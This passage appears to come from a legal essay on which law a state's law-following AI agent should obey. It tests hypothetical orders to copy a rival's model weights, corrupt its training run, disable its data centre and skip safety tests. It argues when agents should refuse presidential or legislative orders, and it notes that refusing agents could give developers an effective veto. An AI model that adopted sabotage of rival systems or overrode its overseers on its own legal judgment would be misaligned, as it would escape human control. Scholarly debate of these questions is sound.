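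These rules narrow the conflict. Without a clear presidential order or statute to the contrary, an American agent should follow customary international law and interpret its statutory powers as authorizing only what international law permits. The rules give much less protection once a top official has decided to violate international law. A court would probably treat a specific presidential finding as overriding custom and decline to enforce the UN Charter. That leaves open whether the president has a legal duty to obey the Charter.

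### The 1989 opinion

William Barr, who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel and later served twice as attorney general, answered that the president has no such duty under American law. The FBI had asked the office to reconsider its 1980 opinion that agents had no authority to seize a fugitive in a foreign country without that country's consent. That opinion reasoned partly that Congress could not have meant to authorize "reasonable and necessary" methods that violated international law. Barr rejected it in the office's *Authority of the Federal Bureau of Investigation To Override International Law* (1989).

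He argued that customary international law changes when states depart from it. After 1945, for example, several states claimed fishing zones 200 miles wide in what had been international waters, and within a few decades such zones were generally accepted. In his view, a country that could never depart from custom would be a "passive bystander", bound by rules that others made. He concluded that a president acting within his constitutional powers must be able to override custom.

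Barr then argued that the *Charming Betsy* rule does not apply to broad statutes that equip the executive to do its core work, such as those allowing the FBI to investigate and arrest. In his view, courts should presume that Congress gives the president's agency as much freedom to act as the president himself has. Reading international law into such statutes, he wrote, would let foreign nations define the content of American law.

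Barr spent four paragraphs on Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. He argued that courts cannot apply it because it is not self-executing, that the decision whether to comply is therefore political, and that unexecuted treaties "are not legally binding on the political branches". He did not claim that breaking the Charter would be lawful under international law, and he told Congress later that year that seizing people in another country without its consent would violate customary international law.

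In the same opinion, Barr thought the president or the attorney general could order a breach of international law, but he advised against leaving such decisions to lower officials. He explained that the courts had accepted these orders because the executive makes political decisions about foreign relations, and that this basis may be weaker below cabinet rank. An AI agent and the officer who instructs it are both well below that rank. So even on the most permissive American view, there is a good case for designing the agent to comply with international law until someone senior has expressly ordered it not to.

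Bertrand and Cohen (2026) reported in *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law* that the legal opinion on seizing Maduro built on this earlier opinion. The lawyers who set the Charter aside still required the operation to comply with the law of armed conflict, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*. The reason is probably domestic law. The unwritten exception that protects officials from American criminal statutes covers military operations only if they comply with the law of armed conflict. An agent that checked only American law might therefore have planned the raid with great care for civilians without asking whether international law allowed the raid itself.

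### The case against the opinion

Ryan Goodman, a law professor, gives the most detailed reply in *Maduro Capture Operation and the President's Duty to Faithfully Execute U.N. Charter*, published by Just Security. His main objection is that Barr confused whether courts can enforce a treaty with whether it binds the president. A treaty that courts cannot enforce may still bind the president, just as some constitutional provisions do even though nobody can sue over them. The Constitution makes "all" treaties supreme law and requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. In 2008 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee stated that this duty covers treaties "whether self-executing or not".

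Goodman also compares the wording of the Charter's articles. In *Medellín* the Supreme Court stressed that under Article 94 each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice, which sounds like a promise of future action. Under Article 2(4), by contrast, members "shall refrain" from force. When the Charter was before the Senate, the secretary of state described this rule as binding on members. The Justice Department has sometimes taken Goodman's position. After American forces captured the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega, the department's lawyers accepted that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war was "the law of the land" and disputed only whether a court could enforce it.

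The old cases support Barr less than he suggests. He quoted Marshall's remark in *Brown v. United States* (1814) that a customary usage is a guide the sovereign "follows or abandons at his will". But the Court held in *Brown* that the executive could not confiscate enemy property on land without authority from Congress. When the dissenters in *The Paquete Habana* quoted the same remark, the majority replied that the actual decision in *Brown* supported the majority's position. *The Law of Nations and the Constitution* (2018) goes further, arguing that neither the *Charming Betsy* nor another of Marshall's cases recognized that even Congress had the power to violate the law of nations.

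Goodman has the better textual argument, because the Constitution doesn't distinguish between treaties that courts enforce and treaties that they don't. His main difficulty is *Medellín*, where the Court wrote that a treaty is not binding domestic law unless it is self-executing or implemented by statute. Goodman has to read this as a statement only about what binds courts. That reading is plausible, because Medellín was asking a court for relief, but it isn't the most natural one.

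The courts are unlikely to settle the matter. In *Al-Bihani v. Obama* (2010), Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote that courts "may not interfere" with the president's war powers on the basis of international norms that have not been enacted into American law. He added that this did not mean the political branches should disregard those norms. In *On the Legality of the Venezuela Invasion* (Executive Functions), Jack Goldsmith concludes that the executive's own precedents are the only legal framework that matters in practice. He thinks they could support the raid even though it "pretty clearly" violated the UN Charter, but he warns that such support does not make an operation lawful.

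Those precedents depend heavily on one another. *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026) found that the Venezuela opinion repeatedly supports its central claims by citing the office's earlier opinions, including Barr's, with little or no discussion of the Constitution or court decisions. The Venezuela opinion also does not explain why an opinion about FBI arrests should cover a raid by fleets of military aircraft. An AI agent searching for authority on the president's power might find half a dozen opinions that agree and mistake them for a consensus, even though one office wrote them all.

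The instruction "obey American law" could therefore produce two different agents. One would refuse only what an American court would stop, so it would attack the data centre once the president had signed. The other would follow whatever law binds the president, so it would refuse to attack if it agreed with Goodman. The first is closer to Holmes's bad man, and the second to Hart's internal point of view.

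### The same instruction in other states

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives custom a much stronger position. Article 25 makes the general rules of international law part of federal law and ranks them above statutes. These rules are mainly custom and include the ban on force. Article 26 makes it unconstitutional to prepare a war of aggression. Ordinary treaties rank lower, with the same status as the statute that approves them. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed parliament to override a tax treaty with Turkey with a later law, much as in *Whitney v. Robertson*.

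In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff of the German army refused to continue working on a military software project because he feared that it would support the invasion of Iraq, in breach of the ban on force. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for him in 2005. It seriously doubted that the invasion was lawful, but it based its ruling on his freedom of conscience. An AI agent has no such freedom under German law, so its designer would have to base any refusal by the agent on Article 25 of the Basic Law.

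Under Article 94 of the Dutch constitution, officials and courts may not apply a statute if doing so would conflict with a treaty provision that is "binding on all persons", meaning one that can apply directly to people without further legislation. Many human rights provisions qualify. It is doubtful that the UN Charter's ban on force does, since it is addressed to states. Customary international law has no such priority over statutes in Dutch courts.

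Article 15 of Russia's constitution makes treaties and generally recognized principles of international law part of the legal system, and gives treaties priority over conflicting statutes. Since 2020, Article 79 has provided that Russia will not carry out an international body's decision if it rests on an interpretation of a treaty that conflicts with the constitution, though the treaty itself stays in force. The Constitutional Court decides whether there is a conflict. In 2017, before the amendment, it used a similar power to rule that Russia need not pay about €1.9 billion that the European Court of Human Rights had awarded to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

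Suppose each state's legislature passed a statute clearly authorizing order 3, and each state's intelligence service had an agent whose only legal instruction was to obey domestic law.

| State | Domestic rule on the conflict | Agent's likely response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A later, clear statute prevails | Obeys |
| Germany | Custom outranks the statute | Refuses |
| Netherlands | Only treaty provisions binding on all persons outrank the statute | Probably obeys |
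| Russia | Treaties outrank the statute | Should refuse |

Which agent is more cautious depends on whether the international rule is custom or a treaty, and on whom it addresses. The Dutch agent was not the more cautious here, although lawyers often describe the Netherlands as strongly monist and Germany as dualist towards treaties. If the two states had instead joined a treaty that directly forbade any person to copy model weights, the Dutch agent might refuse where the German one obeyed a later statute. Dualist states would first have to implement such a treaty in domestic law.

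The Russian entry describes the constitution's text, not how the state behaves. Article 15 was in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A Russian AI agent that followed that article literally would obey the law more closely than the officials giving it orders, and they would presumably have its instructions changed.

Incorporating a disputed rule into domestic law also doesn't make it clear. The legality of Order 1, copying the weights, depends on whether international law forbids intruding into foreign networks without damaging them. A German court that doubted whether a general rule of international law existed would have to ask the Federal Constitutional Court. An agent already inside the rival developer's network has no court to ask and would probably have to rely on its government's view, and states disagree about sovereignty.

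### Why domestic law is no excuse

Whichever of these arrangements a state has, under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties it may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A narrow exception covers a state whose consent to the treaty plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may make treaties. Article 3 of the Articles on State Responsibility applies the same principle to customary international law.

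The principle is much older than either text. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other vessels that the Confederacy used to attack Union shipping. Britain argued that its statutes had not given the government enough power to stop the ships. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal in Geneva rejected this argument and ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million in gold. If gaps in domestic law excused a state, any state could escape its obligations by leaving gaps or by passing a statute that permitted the breach.

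A state's international obligation does not by itself require the state's agents to refuse to act against it. Such an obligation usually requires the state to achieve a result and lets it decide how its own institutions will do so. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, after the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to take all necessary measures to prevent the execution. The Court ruled the following year that the United States had breached that order. The prison staff had acted lawfully under Texas law, and the ruling did not make them wrongdoers.

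International law holds individuals responsible for some crimes, but the test orders come in peacetime, so they would rarely involve war crimes. The crime of aggression covers only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action. So a human officer who disabled the rival's data centre under orders would probably commit no international crime, though she would be carrying out her state's breach. An AI agent with the same duties would have no international duty to refuse.

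The sponsoring state can choose how to meet its international obligation not to attack the rival's data centre. It could let its lawyers block the operation, require a minister's approval, or build an agent that would refuse to attack even with the president's authorisation. Any of these would meet the obligation if it prevented the attack. If the attack still went ahead and the equipment burned, the sponsoring state would owe the rival reparation, even if the agent had complied with every domestic statute it was told to follow.

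## How a state can make its own arms-race conduct lawful

A German agent would probably refuse to disable the data centre because German law ranks custom above statutes. But two-thirds majorities in Germany's two legislative chambers could amend that rule, and the agent's answer could then change. Legalization is a state's changing, reading or leaving its own legal obligations so that conduct it wants becomes lawful. The possibility of legalization supports a general argument against relying on domestic law:

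1. A law-following AI refuses only what its governing law forbids.
2. If that law is the sponsoring state's own, the state can change it.
3. A state under competitive pressure has reason to change it.
4. So the AI restrains the state only as far as the state restrains itself.

Thomas Hobbes made much the same argument about rulers in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him is not subject to the law, because "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that even a legislature with unlimited powers has to follow rules about who votes and how. Its members, as private people, must also obey a statute until they repeal it by that procedure. "The state can change its law" may therefore mean that several hundred legislators could change it together, while the official who gives the agent its orders could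 not. Hobbes's argument is stronger when fewer people are needed to legalize an operation.

Kolt and colleagues count law's ability to change over time among its advantages as a guide for AI. That ability helps when legislators repair an outdated rule, but it also lets a government remove a rule that is working as intended. An "any lawful use" clause in a military contract covers more uses whenever the law becomes more permissive.

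Some evidence suggests that competition pushes standards down. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI. But they also note that American engineers developed formal risk analysis for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union, and that elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk the public should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West think lower thresholds would weaken the United States because adversaries could exploit unreliable systems. A state in an arms race may therefore have better reasons to keep its rules than to relax them.

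### Statutes, exemptions and treaty withdrawal

The most direct way for a state to make its conduct lawful is to pass a new statute. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 statute appeared to require. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which permitted much of the same surveillance, and Bush signed it four days after a senator introduced it. A longer-lasting statute followed in 2008 and gave the phone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits. A law-following agent asked to intercept the calls would probably have refused in 2006 and agreed in many cases in late 2007.

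Legislators can also write an exception before anyone needs it. The European Union's AI Act sets testing and risk management requirements for high-risk AI systems, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company uses them. The European Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military systems, and the member states' governments added national security during the negotiations.

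The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has a narrower exemption than the AI Act. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition. An agent relying on the convention's exemption would still have to check international law.

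A state can end a treaty obligation to other states by leaving the treaty, but not by passing a statute. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They cited the growing threat from Russia, which had never joined. Finland's parliament also approved withdrawal, by 157 votes to 18. Under Article 20 of the convention, a state must give notice and explain its reasons, and its withdrawal takes effect six months later. The withdrawals of the Baltic states took effect on December 27, 2025, Finland's on January 10, 2026 and Poland's on February 20. As far as the convention was concerned, an agent ordered to lay anti-personnel mines along the Finnish border should have refused on January 9 but could have obeyed the next day.

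A state at war when the six months end remains a member until the war is over. This rule prevented Ukraine from leaving, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the convention does not provide for suspension.

The rules that matter most for orders 1 to 3 are harder to escape. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the ban on force is also part of customary international law, which a state cannot withdraw from. A sponsoring state can make an attack on the rival's data centre legal under its own law, but it will still owe the rival reparation.

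### Secret directives and legal opinions

A president can act faster with a directive that the public never sees. *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), a Justice Department opinion, mentions a classified presidential memorandum that identified certain drug cartels as "designated terrorist organizations" and directed the whole government to combat them. The opinion also adopts analysis from the department's earlier opinions about this campaign without repeating it, so readers of the published text cannot check all of the reasoning.

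A secret directive can tell officials how to use powers they already have, though it cannot repeal a statute. It can also settle a disputed fact on which later legal conclusions depend. In an AI race, for example, a president might secretly determine that a rival's training run threatened the nation's survival. Every lawyer who later reviewed an order to corrupt that run would start from this determination.

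The Venezuela opinion also shows how much a legal opinion depends on the question asked. The legal adviser to the National Security Council asked whether the president could order the operation "consistent with domestic law". Officials explained the facts to the lawyers on December 22, 2025, and the lawyers finished the opinion the next day. Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* points out that the White House chooses both the questions that the Office of Legal Counsel answers and the facts it is given.

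In passages quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Hypocrisy Implies a Moral Code*, the lawyers acknowledged that the raid would be an armed conflict under international law, but wrote that they had "not reached a definitive conclusion" about how that law would apply.

The Justice Department published a redacted version of the opinion on January 13, 2026, and some readers took it to approve more than it did. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, summarized the opinion as finding the raid consistent with both domestic and international law. But the passage she quoted supports only a power under domestic law to exceed the limits of international law. An AI agent could make the same mistake if it read the opinion's conclusion but not its reasoning.

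The lawyers were cautious even about domestic law. Just Security observes that they did not themselves find that the raid fell short of a war requiring Congress's approval, but wrote that the president "likely could conclude" this. They accepted that heavy American losses or unrest in Venezuela might lead to a longer conflict, but gave these risks little weight because officials had assured them there was no contingency plan for either. This reasoning gives officials an incentive not to plan for failure. Because the opinion left the decision to the president, a careful agent would ask to see that decision as well as the opinion.

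### Immunity and pardons

An opinion that turns out to be wrong can also protect the people who relied on it from prosecution. In Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, Jack Goldsmith compares the attorney general's power to issue such opinions to an advance pardon. The phrase "golden shield" comes from John Rizzo, a former CIA general counsel, who used it for the opinions approving the agency's harsh interrogations after the September 11 attacks. Eric Holder called the programme unlawful before he became President Obama's attorney general, but in office he announced that the department would not prosecute anyone who had followed its legal advice in good faith.

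Goldsmith gives three reasons why the shield works. The attorney general exercises the president's power to determine what the law means for the executive branch. Courts consider it unfair to punish someone who reasonably relied on an authorized official's assurance that an act was legal. And each administration hesitates to prosecute people who relied on its predecessor's legal opinions, because officials would then stop trusting its own opinions. Goldsmith doubts that this last restraint will survive the current administration, but he thinks convictions would still be difficult to obtain.

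The administration obtained such an opinion for its strikes on suspected drug boats. The Intercept (2025) quoted a senior defence official who called it a "get out of jail free card" for the military. The lawyers were less confident about the raid on Venezuela. According to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026), they thought American personnel were probably protected because they would be carrying out assigned duties, but warned that the limits of this protection were unsettled.

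A pardon protects people after they have acted. On December 24, 1992, President George H.W. Bush pardoned six people involved in the Iran-Contra affair. One of them, former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, was due to stand trial less than two weeks later. The pardon ended the case against him but did not make the conduct he was accused of lawful.

A pardon is the weakest kind of legalization for an AI agent, because the agent has no prison sentence to fear and the rule it would break remains in force. A pardon could still affect the agent indirectly, since an engineer who expected one might be more willing to remove the agent's legal restrictions.

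### Comparing the six means

The table compares the examples by how quickly the state could act, what the public knew and who had to agree.

| Means | Example | Speed | Publicity | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Protect America Act | Four days from introduction to signature | Public | Both houses of Congress and the president |
| Secret directive | Memorandum on cartels | On signature | Secret | President |
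| Executive legal opinion | Venezuela raid | One day after the lawyers heard the facts | Secret for three weeks | A few government lawyers |
| National security exemption | EU AI Act | About three years to enact, then immediate | Public text, often secret use | Legislators once, then the agency using it |
| Treaty withdrawal | Landmine ban | Six months after notice | Public | Government and parliament |
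| Pardon | Iran-Contra | On signature | Public | President |

How many people must approve the same step, such as leaving a treaty, varies by country. Finland's parliament voted on leaving the landmine ban, but American presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as Donald Trump did in 2019 with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That treaty also required six months' notice.

In these examples, the methods that needed only a president or a few lawyers changed what officials believed the law allowed, or what might happen to them if they broke it, but left statutes and treaties as they were. New statutes and treaty withdrawals changed the law itself, but they took more people and happened in public. An exemption combines the two in a dangerous way, because legislators approve it openly and an agency can then use it in secret for years.

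A designer can therefore make legalization harder by deciding what counts as a change in the law. If an agent recognized only statutes, treaties and court decisions, the government would have to persuade a legislature before doing something the law forbade. If the agent also accepted every legal opinion from the executive branch, two or three lawyers could authorize the same thing overnight.

### Predicting what a court would decide

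O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem in Question 4 of their research agenda, which is about how an agent should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares. If many agents acted on such conclusions, they could destabilize the legal system. The agent might also find no answer in the law.

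"Which Legal System Should a State's Law-Following AI Obey?" leans toward having the agent predict how a court would rule, since courts already have the authority to settle legal disputes. Similarly, when American federal judges must apply a state's law that the state's own courts have left unclear, they estimate how the state's highest court would decide.

The agent would have to make this prediction honestly. A federal judge may not base a prediction on the fact that a crucial state judge takes bribes. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly would not want an agent to assume that it could intimidate jurors, hide evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon. These things might change how a case ended, but not whether the conduct was legal.

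A more serious limitation of the approach, which its proponents acknowledge, is that many of the rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. If the agent corrupted the rival developer's training run, the developer might never find out. If it did find out and sued, the government could withhold evidence by claiming it was a state secret, and the judges might decide that foreign affairs were a matter for the president. An agent that predicted the lawsuit's actual outcome would predict a dismissal. If it treated dismissal as approval, it would consider nearly every covert operation lawful.

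It would be better for the agent to predict how a court would rule if it had to decide whether the operation was legal. But the agent would have few judgments to learn from, and if it were trained mostly on the government's own opinions, it could predict that the court would reason like the Office of Legal Counsel.

Congress could create a court for these disputes. In Question 9, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of federal judges should settle disputes about the law governing AI agents, so that no single judge could change the behaviour of all of them. A panel reviewing covert work would have to meet in secret, like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally hears only the government's side. That court began approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized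 it. A secret court is a better check than none, but its approval can make an unlawful programme look lawful for years.

### Whether an agent may reject the president's reading

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch to use agents that sometimes refuse to follow the president's interpretation of the law (Question 8). They note that the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, and a law requiring such agents might intrude on that power.

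The power has a respectable basis, since the president cannot faithfully execute the laws without deciding what they mean. Clarke and Epps (2025) write in *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* that few people would dispute that constitutional law is "not only for the courts". Lawyers disagree about how much weight the president's reading should have against a court's.

In the past, presidents rarely used this power themselves. They usually left legal questions to the attorney general and the Office of Legal Counsel, and accepted that government lawyers would sometimes block what they wanted, Goldsmith writes in *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* (Executive Functions). He thinks the second Trump administration abandoned this practice by hiring lawyers for their loyalty, dismissing the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, and moving legal decisions into the White House.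 A February 2025 executive order made the president's and attorney general's legal opinions "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties".

An AI agent is not an employee, so the order does not literally apply to it. It also forbids employees to present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, which an agent that declined to act would not be doing. But the president could easily issue a new order that mentioned AI agents, so the wording does little to answer Question 8.

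A better argument for allowing refusal is that the president would keep the same authority over people. If an agent refused to corrupt the training run, the president could still order a human officer to do it. Soldiers must already refuse patently illegal orders, and an article in Lawfare explains that this duty would hold even if the president who gave the order were immune. Congress could reasonably decide that a machine doing an officer's job should be at least as hard to misuse as the officer.

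The argument becomes weaker as agents replace people. The president can replace an officer who refuses with one who agrees, but thousands of copies of the same agent would all refuse. If no human still knew how to do the work, the agent's developer would in effect have a veto over the president. The president's reading of the law might also be correct, in which case the agent would block a lawful order from an elected official.

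A sensible compromise would have the agent accept the president's reading where the law is open to reasonable disagreement, and refuse where a statute or court decision plainly contradicts it. That is close to the standard for soldiers. The agent would refuse an order to murder a rival candidate, but would probably obey an order resting on a long legal opinion with dozens of citations. The 1989 opinion on overriding international law, discussed in Just Security's *Revisiting the Office of Legal Counsel's Override Opinion*, would probably count as a reasonable reading because later government lawyers have relied on it.

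If the agent had to accept every reading, a president could legalize an operation by announcing that it was legal. Goldsmith thinks a presidency that worked this way would be lawless except where courts or Congress stopped it. The agents might make this easier. Another Lawfare article predicts that presidents will have their own AI model in the Oval Office, largely free of the legal and policy constraints that apply elsewhere in government.

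### Skipping the safety tests

Unlike the other orders, order 4 (skipping the required safety tests at home) breaks domestic law from the start. Few international rules apply unless the model causes harm abroad, so an agent that followed only international law might well obey. An agent that follows domestic law should refuse, and its refusal would do some good because the officials rushing to release the model may be the ones supposed to enforce the tests.

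The state could get the agent to obey by repealing the testing requirement. It might not need to if the law contained an exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act. That exemption would cover a model built solely for an intelligence service, but not one that the developer also planned to sell to hospitals, because that model would not be "exclusively" for national security. Leaving a treaty would matter only if the tests were a treaty requirement that domestic law had adopted.

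A president who could not persuade the legislature might decline to enforce the law. In January 2025 Trump instructed the attorney general not to enforce a statute that effectively banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, and to tell companies they could ignore it. Goldsmith points out that the Supreme Court ruled in 1838 that presidents have no general power to set laws aside. Alan Rozenshtein, who has also written about law-following AI, told the reporter Charlie Savage that the refusal was "just breathtaking". The ban was still law, so an agent asked to distribute the app should have refused. Similarly, a promise not to prosecute anyone for skipping the safety tests should not persuade the agent, nor should a pardon.

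The hardest case for the agent would be an opinion that the testing law was unconstitutional. In April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their official records, was unconstitutional, and advised Trump that he did not have to comply. According to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026), a federal judge found on May 20 that the act was probably constitutional and ordered most White House staff to follow it. An agent that accepted the opinion would have been free to delete records for several weeks before the ruling. Government lawyers could write a similar opinion arguing that mandatory tests interfered with the president's power to defend the country.

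An agent should not skip the tests just because of such an opinion. Courts normally presume that statutes are constitutional, and waiting for a ruling would only delay the government, whereas releasing a dangerous model might be impossible to undo. The agent should therefore refuse order 4 until the legislature changes the law, a court strikes it down or a real exemption applies. Domestic law restrains the state more clearly on this order than on any other, but the legislature can remove that restraint.

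The president would have even less control over the testing law if an American state had passed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But a state generally cannot regulate how a federal agency does its work, so its law would restrain a private developer much more effectively than it would an intelligence service.

### Replies, and states where power is not divided

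One argument for domestic law is that constitutions are hard to amend. In the United States, an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. This protects Americans' basic rights from a government acting in haste, but it does little to constrain the test orders, because the Constitution has no rule about model weights or safety tests and gives foreigners abroad few rights. Amendment rules offer even less protection where one party controls the process. In February 2018, China's ruling Communist Party announced a proposal to remove the president's two-term limit, and the legislature approved it two weeks later by 2,958 votes to 2.

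Courts and legislatures can also refuse to cooperate. The ruling on presidential records is a good example, but historians brought that case over a law that everyone knew had been suspended. The victims of a covert operation may not know they have anything to sue over. Congress has struggled to stop even operations that the government announces. American strikes on suspected drug boats began in September 2025, and fifteen months later Bert (2026), in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, was still arguing that a unified Congress could end them through the annual defence act. In China, courts cannot strike down statutes, and legislators who owe their seats to the ruling party are unlikely to reject its security programme.

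Legalization can take time, which matters in a race that a few months might decide. The six months' notice required to leave the landmine ban gave other states a chance to respond. But the Protect America Act took four days and the Venezuela opinion only one. The delay depends on the procedure, and a government that needs nobody else's consent can finish as soon as its lawyers have drafted the text.

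Legalization leaves written records, which have sometimes allowed a later government to correct it. On January 15, 2009, five days before President Bush left office, *Status of Certain OLC Opinions* (2009) confirmed that several claims about presidential power in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions from 2001 to 2003 no longer represented the office's views. This came too late for the detainees whom the CIA had already interrogated, and a similar correction would come too late for a developer whose training run an agent had already corrupted.

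If a government never loses power, there may be no successor to read its files, but even entrenched governments sometimes fall. After Germany reunified in 1990, its courts convicted East German border guards who had shot people trying to escape, although East German law, as officials had applied it, permitted the shootings. The courts held that this law, properly read in light of the human rights treaty East Germany had joined, did not justify killing unarmed people. An AI agent that followed East German law might have fired or refused, depending on whether it followed the officials' reading or the courts' later one.

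The best reply is that an agent that requires a real legal basis still blocks every act for which nobody has provided one. It would stop an intelligence chief who ordered sabotage without telling the president, or a president who wanted to skip the safety tests without asking the legislature. The AI still restrains the state only as far as the state restrains itself, but that conclusion understates what the AI can do, because many abuses of power come from officials who lack the authority or votes to legalize what they want, or are afraid to try.

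This reply also assumes that more than one person has a say in making the law. Kolt and colleagues claim that legal rules are legitimate at least in democratic societies governed by the rule of law. Where a ruler can make law by signing a decree, the agent would still stop subordinates from acting on their own, but it would stop the ruler only until he signed one. It might even strengthen his position, because an agent that followed only his law would carry out a decree that some human officers would leak or refuse to carry out.

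A race between two such different states would put pressure on the one with stronger institutions, because its agents would have to wait for findings, votes and court rulings when the rival's agents needed only a signature. Officials would probably cite this difference when asking the legislature for broader exemptions, and legislators would have to decide how much of their own control to give up to keep pace.

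## Rules for choosing the governing law, tested on the same orders

A legislature that grants its intelligence service a broader exemption changes what the sponsoring state's law permits. Whoever designs or buys the agent can also change which law it checks. At least five rules are possible, and each specifies when the agent refuses an order:

1. Sponsor's law: the agent refuses if carrying out the order would violate the sponsoring state's own law, including its rules about who must approve an operation.
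2. Target's law: the agent refuses if the act would violate the law of the target state, here the rival.
3. Every applicable law: the agent refuses if the act would violate international law or the law of any state that claims to govern the act.
4. Sponsor's law plus international law: the agent refuses if the act would violate the sponsor's law or any international obligation of the sponsoring state, even one that the sponsor's law lets officials ignore.
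5. Sponsor's law plus a narrow core: the agent refuses if the act would violate the sponsor's law, or if it is an international crime so plain that any soldier would have to refuse it, such as genocide, torture or the shooting of prisoners.

The table applies these rules to the four test orders. It assumes that the sponsoring state is the United States or a country with similar law, that the right officials have signed the right documents for the three operations abroad, that the rival has done nothing to justify a response, and that the testing law is still in force. "Disputed" means the answer depends on which reading of international law the agent adopts.

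| Rule | 1. Copy the weights | 2. Corrupt the training run | 3. Disable the data centre | 4. Skip the safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's law | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys | Refuses |
| Target's law | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Obeys |
| Every applicable law | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Sponsor's law plus international law | Disputed | Disputed | Refuses | Refuses |
| Sponsor's law plus a narrow core | Obeys | Obeys | Probably obeys | Refuses |

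The rows for the sponsor's law and the target's law are exact opposites. The rival's criminal code protects the developer's computers but does not cover how another country tests a model at home. An agent that checked only the rival's law would therefore refuse all three operations abroad and skip the safety tests.

Kolt and colleagues list the location of the people an agent affects as one way to pick a jurisdiction. This is often sensible for an agent that sells bicycles to foreigners. But no intelligence service would choose its target's law, because that would let the rival decide what the agent may do. If the rival's legislature made it a crime to send its citizens uncensored news, the agent would refuse to send any.

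Disabling the data centre is the clearest breach of international law among the test orders, but an agent whose only extra limit is the narrow core would probably do it. The core contains only crimes, and international law treats the attack as a wrong by the sponsoring state but seldom as a crime by the person who carries it out. A German agent would refuse the order even if it followed only its sponsor's law, because German law ranks customary international law above statutes.

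### Obeying every law at once

Most states spy on other states, and almost every state makes it a crime to spy on its own government. The United States does this through the Espionage Act of 1917, and in 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data that bear on national security. An agent that obeyed every applicable law could not copy a file from a foreign ministry, pay an informant or log in with a stolen password. It could read newspapers and look at satellite pictures only where the target state had not banned those activities.

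States spy partly to reassure themselves. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972, each side used its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and the treaty forbade either side to interfere with the other's. In an AI race, a state that cannot find out how far its rival has got may assume the worst and go faster. Copying the rival's model weights goes well beyond checking its progress, but a rule against all spying would forbid both.

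Following every law can also be impossible. An agent could obey laws that only forbid things by doing nothing, but some laws require action. Suppose a court in the sponsoring state orders the agent to hand over files stored on a server in China. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone from giving data stored there to a foreign court without official approval. Without that approval, the agent would break Chinese law if it handed over the files and the sponsoring state's law if it kept them.

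### The argument from democracy

The case for limiting AI agents by law rather than by a company's values rests largely on legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic the law, though imperfect, has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. They quote Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote in a 2019 dissent that the framers of the US Constitution split the legislature into bodies with different electorates so that a new law would need support from a supermajority of representatives. Kolt and colleagues add that the public can comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, while few people outside an AI company have any say in how it trains its models.

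As an argument about which law a state's agent should follow, it would go roughly like this:

1. Elected representatives enact a democracy's laws.
2. Enactment by elected representatives gives a law authority.
3. An AI agent should take its limits from a source that has authority.
4. So a democracy's AI agent should take its limits from that democracy's law.

This conclusion also allows other limits. None of the premises supports the stronger claim that the agent should check only the sponsor's law.

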